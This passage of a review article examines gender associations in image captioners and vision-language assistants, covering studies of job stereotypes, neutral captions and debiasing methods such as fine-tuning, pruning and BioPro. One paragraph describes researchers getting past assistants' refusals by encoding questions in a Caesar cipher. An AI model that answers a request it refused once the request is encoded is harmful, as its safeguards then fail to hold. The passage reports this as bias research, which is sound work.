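| OpenCLIP, 2 billion | 41% | −26 | 47% | +32 | 49% | −30 |
| BLIP-2 | 61% | −28 | 56% | +28 | – | – |
| PaliGemma | 44% | +1 | 36% | −26 | – | – |

Darur and colleagues conclude that the original test exaggerated CLIP's lean towards women and understated it in both OpenCLIP models. The published table gives −32 for the larger OpenCLIP model with the hint in words, but its accuracy was 63% on men and 31% on women, so the gap should be +32, which means the hint reversed the lean instead of strengthening it. Most of the changes with the red circle are only 4 to 6 points, which could easily be due to chance with 115 pictures per gender.

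The argument that a test should allow for a model's weaknesses is sound, but these hints didn't remove the weakness. Accuracy mostly stayed below 50%, and the text hint made BLIP-2 and PaliGemma less accurate. A small difference in method may also explain why BLIP-2 had a gap of −28 here but +9 on the same kind of pictures in the original VisoGender study. Hall and colleagues compared the probabilities of the next word, while Darur and colleagues compared whole sentences.

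Researchers can't always limit a test to pictures that show only one person. Kay and colleagues dropped hairdressers from their study because too many of the pictures also showed a client, but PAO-EvalBias includes hairdressers.

### The labels depend on the surroundings too

The people who label the pictures also use the surroundings, as some did with the wheelie photograph in COCO. Kay and colleagues asked three people to label each search result. For "firefighter", a majority agreed on the label for only 64% of the pictures. Many showed dark silhouettes in uniform, which some labellers still marked as male.

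Labels for jobs can have the same problem. Kay and colleagues decided not to ask whether the person in a picture did the job, because the answer might depend on whether people thought a man or a woman could do it. The annotators of PAO-EvalBias had to make that judgement when they filtered the pictures. If they wanted clearer evidence, such as a scalpel or an operating theatre, to accept a woman as a surgeon than to accept a man, the remaining pictures of women and men would differ for that reason alone. High agreement between annotators wouldn't rule this out, because they could share the same expectations.

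Having only two gender categories adds to the difficulty. A captioner probably relies on the surroundings most when a person's appearance doesn't clearly suggest either gender. Such people are likely to be missing or mislabelled, so the tests leave out many of the pictures in which a motorcycle or an apron would most influence the gender word.

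## Do vision-language assistants show the same associations, and what reduces them?

Vision-language assistants, the chat models that take images, link many of the same jobs to men or women as captioning and matching models do. But they rarely call a clearly visible woman a man, so the links appear mainly in their answers about jobs and their guesses about people whose gender isn't clear from the picture. Developers can weaken these links, but most remedies also make the model worse at other tasks or remove correct gender words.

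A vision-language assistant usually has three parts. An image network, often CLIP's, turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a connector converts these into a form a large language model can process. The language model then writes the reply. FIBER also contained a network trained on text, but an assistant's language model is much larger, and its developers have trained it to follow instructions. The wording of a request can therefore change whether the reply mentions gender, and the assistant can decline to answer.

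Refusing to answer can hide an association without removing it. In *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) showed assistants photographs of people in seven occupations and asked them to pick each person's income and education from a list. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro refused. When the researchers encoded the questions with a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, GPT-4V and Gemini answered, but GPT-4o still refused. Both models that answered picked higher education more often for men than for women, and Gemini also picked higher incomes for men.

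### Jobs, skills and character

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 open assistants on 5,000 photographs of adults, balanced between men and women. The researchers had already used another assistant to remove photographs that revealed the person's job. They asked whether the person had a certain trait or skill, or would suit a certain job, with "yes", "no" and "unsure" as the options. "Unsure" was the only justified answer because a picture can't show these things, but the seven families of models chose it for only 9% to 31% of the questions on average.

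For each of 20 traits, 21 skills and 40 jobs, the researchers compared the average probability of "yes" for men and for women. They called a word biased if the difference was significant at p < 0.001, a level at which chance would rarely produce even one biased word per model.

The models most strongly linked construction workers, labourers and carpenters with men, and hairdressers, nurses and secretaries with women. Three InternVL2 models showed bias for more than 80% of the jobs, compared with under 40% for most LLaVA-1.5 and MobileVLM models. All seven model families matched the annotators' gender labels for 95–97% of the photographs, so a count of gender errors would have missed most of this bias.

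The results for traits and skills fit common stereotypes less well. The models linked leadership and working under pressure with men, but multitasking, planning and clear communication with women. They also tended to link unflattering traits such as "arrogant" and "moody" with men.

The share of biased words doesn't show how large the differences are, because a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation is enough for a word to count as biased if the test pools all 5,000 photographs. In *GenderBias-VL*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the size of the effect. They generated pictures of workers and used an image editor to change each worker's gender while keeping most of the scene. They then asked assistants to choose between two similar jobs, one mostly male and one mostly female, such as chief executive and executive secretary. The full set has 34,581 pairs of questions about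 177 jobs.

For each pair of jobs, they computed how much the person's gender changed the probability of the correct answer:

executive shift = p("executive" | man) − p("executive" | woman), on pictures of executives

secretary shift = p("secretary" | woman) − p("secretary" | man), on pictures of secretaries

pair bias = (executive shift + secretary shift) / 2

Suppose a model gives "executive" a probability of 0.80 for the male version of an executive's picture and 0.70 for the female version. For a secretary's picture, it gives "secretary" a probability of 0.74 for the female version and 0.60 for the male version. The pair bias is the average of the two gaps, (0.10 + 0.14) / 2, or 12 percentage points.

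Across 15 open models, the average size of the bias was about 3 points, but it was much larger for some pairs of jobs. It reached 37 points for dentists and dental hygienists in InternLM-XComposer2, and 34 for chief executives and executive secretaries in mPLUG-Owl2. The direction of the bias mostly followed the gender makeup of the American workforce, with an average correlation of 0.68 between a job's bias and its share of men or women. The journal version of *GenderBias-VL*, from December 2025, covers 19 open models and again reports widespread bias.

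Xiao and colleagues also tested the effects of picture and text separately. In one version they changed only the person in the picture, and in another they covered the person in grey and changed only the gender word in the question. Jobs that leaned towards men in one version usually did in the other too (average correlation 0.77). The assistants' biases correlated only weakly with those of the CLIP-type image networks inside them (0.26). Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that the language model shapes the bias in both versions. That would explain the pattern, but a language model and an image network could also learn the same links separately from similar data.

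#### Are stronger models more biased?

Both studies report more job bias in stronger models. Part of the reason may be that some weak models barely use the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B chose the right job 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Swapping the order of the two options changed its accuracy by 96 points, which means it nearly always picked the same letter. This leaves little room for it to treat men and women differently, so its low bias of 1.9 points isn't evidence of fairness.

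Among the more accurate models, better performance didn't always come with more bias. InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl2 and InternLM-XComposer2 all chose the right job about 78% of the time, but their average biases were 4.1, 6.5 and 6.3 points.

There is less evidence on commercial models. Xiao and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro on only ten pairs of jobs, all selected because they had produced large biases in open models. Both models showed bias, and Gemini-Pro's was nearly three times as large as GPT-4o's. Because of this selection, the results don't show how biased either model is across ordinary jobs.

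Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the commercial assistants released in 2026. GPT-5 appears to be the newest commercial model in the tests of gender associations. Chen and colleagues used it in their experiment with edited faces, which didn't test captions.

### Descriptions in the assistant's own words

People ask assistants to describe pictures more often than to judge whether a stranger would make a good carpenter. For *Revealing Gender Bias in Language Models through Fashion Image Captioning*, Villalba-Osés, Muñoz-García and Consuegra-Ayala (2025) had GPT-4o, Copilot and Grok write Spanish descriptions of 50 fashion photographs, half of men and half of women. Each assistant described every photograph twice, for a total of 300 captions. If only one of an assistant's two captions for a photograph named a gender, the table uses that one.

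| Assistant | Request | Correct gender | Wrong gender | No gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | describe "the person" | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Copilot | describe "the man or woman" | 44% | 6% | 50% |
| Grok | describe "the person" | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Copilot had consistently written neutral captions when asked about "the person", so it received a different request that made gendered captions more likely. Its greater neutrality is therefore a solid finding. Its 6% error rate isn't comparable with the others, though, and amounts to only three photographs.

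GPT-4o made one mistake, on a woman whose appearance the annotators had labelled as stereotypically male. Only four photographs showed someone whose appearance went against gender stereotype. GPT-4o and Grok each left out gender for three of these four people, although they named it for about 95% of the people who fitted the stereotype. Clothes and hair seem to affect whether these assistants mention gender as well as which gender they name, but four photographs are too few to show how often.

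The results may also differ in English. Many Spanish adjectives have masculine and feminine forms, which makes a neutral description harder to write. A caption that uses "la persona" can avoid the problem, because that phrase takes feminine forms whatever the person's gender.

*VisBias* studied word choice with a larger and more controlled set of 700 photographs, showing 50 men and 50 women in each of seven jobs. Each assistant described every photograph 16 times. Huang and colleagues then looked for words that appeared significantly more often in descriptions of one gender.

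"Doctor" was among the ten words listed for men in Gemini's and LLaVA's descriptions, and "nurse" or "nurses" was among those listed for women in LLaVA's and Midjourney's descriptions. The set had equal numbers of male and female doctors, and of male and female nurses, so these numbers can't explain the difference. Either the models named some people's jobs differently because of their gender, or the photographs of female doctors looked less like pictures of doctors.

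Neither word was on the lists for GPT-4V or GPT-4o, which contained mostly pronouns and words for clothes and hair, such as "tie" and "beard" for men and "blouse" for women. Many of these words may be accurate. A tie that the man is wearing counts as much as one that the model invented, so the lists don't show whether a word reflects a stereotype or a good description.

### Workers whose gender the picture hides

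Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested four assistants on generated pictures of faceless workers, with 60 pictures for each of 15 jobs. When the assistants had to guess a worker's gender, they mostly answered "male". The pictures didn't show the workers' gender, so the assistants must have based these answers on something else.

Makeup artist was the only job for which all four models gave more "female" than "male" answers. For nurses, the share of "female" answers ranged from 42% in LLaVA to 67% in Qwen2-VL. No job held mostly by men in the American workforce received mostly "female" answers. In one case, Qwen2-VL gave the answer "male" with a written explanation that people typically associate flower shops with women but that the job isn't specific to either gender.

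The figures may still look somewhat male to people too. A human annotator removed pictures with visible signs of gender, but may have removed those with long hair and make-up while keeping those with broad shoulders. Human guesses about the same pictures would help show how much of the preference for "male" comes from the models. The researchers did repeat part of the test with real photographs of nurses and construction workers, and the models' answers closely matched those for the generated pictures (correlation 0.90).

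In another experiment, researchers changed only the colour of one piece of clothing and measured how strongly Qwen2-VL's internal signals resembled words for men or women. A pink hat roughly halved a construction worker's association with men, and pink scrubs more than doubled a nurse's association with women compared with blue scrubs. An assistant can therefore pick up a gender cue from a colour when the picture shows no face.

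Marin-Llobet and colleagues also examined Qwen2-VL before instruction training. Its female associations already weakened towards the output, though less than after the training, so instruction training probably strengthened the pattern without creating it. When the model received only the name of a mostly female job, with no picture, its association with women grew towards the output. The language model's knowledge of job stereotypes therefore can't by itself explain the "male" answers, and nobody knows why the picture has this effect.

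### Examples in the prompt

The examples that users often put in a prompt to show the style they want can also change an assistant's choice of gender words, without any change to the model. Xiang and colleagues found that examples showing only men or only women shifted caption errors by a few percentage points at most, as described earlier. The effect on pronouns was much larger.

On VisoGender's pictures of two people, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of the women after eight examples of men, but for 9.7% after eight examples of women. On pictures of one person, MiniCPM's error rate was initially 27.5 points higher for women than for men, but after eight examples of women it was 27.2 points higher for men.

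Part of this may be copying, since eight sentences with "his" make another "his" more likely, whatever the picture shows. Xiang and colleagues also tested three models on general questions about pictures, where the answers didn't have to name a gender. The choice of examples changed the gap between men and women on these questions by at most 1.8 points, which supports their conclusion that gendered examples mostly affect gendered words.

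Developers sometimes choose examples automatically by finding the pictures most similar to the new one, which can reproduce any imbalance in the collection they search. With examples retrieved from COCO, where two thirds of the pictures showed men, Phi-3.5-vision's error rate was about 2.3 points higher for women than for men, a slightly larger gap than when all the examples showed men. Searching a balanced collection reduced the bias, but a search can still return mostly men for a particular picture.

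Including equal numbers of men and women in the examples is an easy precaution, though it won't remove a bias the model already has. Xiang and colleagues propose replacing the real example photographs with generated ones, but this had a small effect. Among captions that named a gender, it reduced the gap in error rates by at most 0.9 points, and usually by less than 0.4.

### Instructions, fine-tuning and pruning

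Girrbach and colleagues compared several remedies on five of their open assistants. The simplest was instructing the model not to judge people by characteristics such as gender or race. Prompt tuning adds 20 learned lists of numbers to the start of the prompt. Pruning removes parts of the language model that matter for the biased answers but seem to matter little for other tasks. Full fine-tuning retrains the main layers of the language model, while LoRA fine-tuning leaves them unchanged and trains small additions.

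In the table below, the bias columns give the average share of words with a significant difference between men and women. The last three columns show how much the models' scores changed on general tests of image understanding.

| Remedy | Biased traits | Biased skills | Biased jobs | MMBench | MME | Seed-Bench-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 48% | 56% | – | – | – |
| Instruction | 80% | 40% | 41% | −11% | −3% | −4% |
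| Prompt tuning | 14% | 2% | 15% | −59% | −57% | −22% |
| Pruning, 10% removed | 54% | 40% | 33% | −35% | −17% | −19% |
| Pruning, 50% removed | 42% | 28% | 31% | −92% | −51% | −73% |
| Full fine-tuning | 38% | 18% | 29% | −24% | −17% | −14% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 56% | 22% | 38% | −10% | −14% | −5% |

Prompt tuning reduced bias the most, but it damaged the models so much that the reduction means little, because a model that can no longer interpret a picture will also treat men and women alike. Pruning had a similar problem, and removing more of the network didn't consistently reduce the bias further.

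Girrbach and colleagues recommend fine-tuning as the best compromise. This seems right for traits and skills, but for jobs the instruction did almost as well as LoRA (41% against 38%), with a similar loss of performance. An instruction also needs no training, and a developer can remove it at any time.

The results behind these averages differ widely between models. Fine-tuning removed almost all the measured bias on jobs and skills in InternVL2-8B, the most biased of the five models, but increased the bias in LLaVA-1.5-13B, the least biased. A developer would therefore need to test each model after fine-tuning it.

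The goal of the training is also odd. All the remedies except the instruction use this loss:

loss = | p("yes") − 0.5 | + | p("no") − 0.5 |

The loss is zero only if "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 50%, which leaves nothing for "unsure". So a model that fully minimized this loss would answer "Is this person arrogant?" with "yes" or "no" at random. Girrbach and colleagues chose the loss because the models often gave "unsure" a low probability already, and because they wanted to stop training from lowering the probability of every valid answer. In the examples they show, fine-tuning made all three options about equally likely. The models' answers then differed less between men and women, but fine-tuning didn't train the models to reply that the question can't be answered from a photograph.

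This training needs no human captions, unlike the reward Qiu and colleagues proposed for FIBER, which is the sum of CLIPScore and CIDEr. But Girrbach and colleagues measured the training's effect only on multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear whether it would change the gender words in a caption.

#### Can researchers target the biased part of the network?

Changing only the part of the network that produces the bias might do less damage. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* tested this idea on LLaVA-1.5-7B. After measuring how much each layer affected the answer, as described earlier, the researchers reduced the weights in six layers, one at a time, to see whether intervening worked best in the layers with the largest effects.

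The study reports a weak correlation of 0.33 between the two. With only six layers, the true correlation could be almost anything, and the published values for those layers give about −0.18 when compared by size of effect. The clearest result is that reducing the weights of a middle language layer hardly changed the bias score, even though that layer had the second-largest effect in the first test.

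The other changes may not have reduced bias. The score is the average probability of "yes" when the question names the wrong gender, such as "Is there a female firefighter in the photo?" for a picture of a man. The researchers count a rise in this score as an improvement, although by that definition a rise would mean more wrong answers. They also warn that weakening the image layers may simply have damaged the model's ability to interpret pictures.

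### Removing gender words only when gender is unclear

*BioPro* proposes a more selective remedy for captions, which aims to make an assistant write "person" when the picture leaves the gender unclear but still write "man" or "woman" when it is clear. The method changes the model's internal signals as it writes a caption and requires no further training.

The researchers generate pictures that are nearly identical except for the person's gender, 5,000 of men and 5,000 of women. They record the model's internal list of numbers for each picture and subtract the woman's list from the man's. They then use singular value decomposition to find the directions along which these differences are largest. The main experiment on LLaVA-1.5 uses two such directions, u₁ and u₂, each of length 1.

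For a new picture with internal signal h, BioPro removes the part that lies along those directions:

new h = h − (h · u₁) u₁ − (h · u₂) u₂

In a simplified case, the signal h is (3, 4) and the only gender direction, u₁, is (1, 0). Removing the gender part changes the signal to (0, 4). The second number, which should describe the objects and the action, is unchanged.

BioPro makes this change only if the signal along u₁ is weak. Pictures that show gender clearly tend to have a stronger signal there, so the researchers set a threshold using COCO pictures with clear and unclear gender. The model keeps the original signal for any picture above the threshold.

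They tested the method on the half of COCO's labelled pictures that they had not used to set the threshold. Annotators had marked some of the people as "unsure", for example because the camera was behind them. The researchers counted how often captions contained a gender word and combined the results into one score, where lower is better:

combined score = √[ (rate when unclear)² + (change in rate when clear)² ]

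| Model | Remedy | Gender word, unclear pictures | Gender word, clear pictures | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | none | 36.2% | 80.3% | 36.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | first instruction | 21.8% | 61.8% | 28.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | second instruction | 16.3% | 54.9% | 30.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | BioPro | 23.0% | 68.7% | 25.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | none | 15.9% | 72.6% | 15.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | first instruction | 8.3% | 48.9% | 25.1 |
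| LLaVA-NeXT | second instruction | 7.1% | 38.7% | 34.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | BioPro | 12.3% | 64.1% | 14.9 |

Instructing the model not to assign a gender when the picture was ambiguous removed more of the unwanted gender words than BioPro did, but also many more of the wanted ones. BioPro had the best combined score on both models, though on LLaVA-NeXT it was only one point better than the unmodified model. Caption quality barely changed.

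On LLaVA-1.5, most of BioPro's advantage over the first instruction comes from the threshold. When the researchers applied the change to every picture, the rates were 20.3% and 61.9%, close to the instruction's rates.

The combined score gives the two kinds of picture equal weight, but COCO has about three times as many clear pictures as unclear ones. If the test half contained about 1,700 unclear and 5,400 clear pictures, BioPro removed gender words from roughly 225 of LLaVA-1.5's captions for unclear pictures and about 620 of its captions for clear ones. For LLaVA-NeXT, the numbers were about 60 and 460. BioPro is more selective than an instruction, but on a collection like COCO it still removes gender words from more captions of clear pictures than of unclear ones. The Equalizer also wrote neutral words more often for people whose gender annotators had labelled.

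The rates also count incorrect gender words, so they show how often BioPro keeps a gender word but not how often that word is correct. On clear pictures, a model that called every woman a man would have the same rate as one that identified everyone's gender correctly.

### Are neutral captions better?

When a picture doesn't show a person's gender, a neutral caption is clearly better than a guess. Researchers disagree about how to caption people whose gender seems obvious. *BioPro* argues that fair treatment doesn't always mean identical treatment, and that a caption should keep gender when the picture shows it clearly. Villalba-Osés and colleagues say neutral captions help a general chatbot avoid stereotypes but are a problem for a system whose task is to label gender.

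Neutral captions leave out information. A blind listener who hears "two people" can't tell them apart by apparent gender, as a sighted person looking at the photograph could. But a gendered word can misgender someone even when their appearance seems clear, and a neutral word avoids that risk.

The choice depends partly on how bad a wrong word is compared with a missing one. Suppose a correct gender word is worth 1, a neutral word 0, and a wrong one costs c. If p is the probability that the gender word is correct, naming the gender is better on average when:

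p − c × (1 − p) > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c)

If naming the wrong gender is nine times as bad as naming the right one is good, the model should name a gender only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. Someone who considers misgendering far worse than that would want the model to be nearly certain, and would almost always prefer "person".

This rule works only if the model's confidence reflects the person in the picture. A captioner may give "man" a high probability because of a motorcycle, and Hirota and colleagues showed that changing the background can alter an assistant's answers. BioPro's threshold could have a similar weakness because it relies on the strength of an internal gender signal, and the experiment with scrubs suggests that pink clothing can strengthen such a signal. BioPro might therefore classify a nurse with a hidden face and pink scrubs as clearly female. Nobody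 seems to have tested it on such pictures.

An assistant can also use neutral wording more often for one gender than the other. In the fashion study, Copilot left out the gender for 64% of the women and 36% of the men. With 25 photographs of each, the difference could be due to chance. But if an assistant regularly wrote "man" for men and "person" for women, it would make no gender errors and still make women less visible.

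Blind and low-vision users have the most at stake in this dispute, but BioPro's tests didn't measure their preferences. An assistant could leave some of the choice to them by starting with a neutral description and mentioning hair, clothes or apparent gender if they ask. A captioner like FIBER can't do this because it stops after one sentence.
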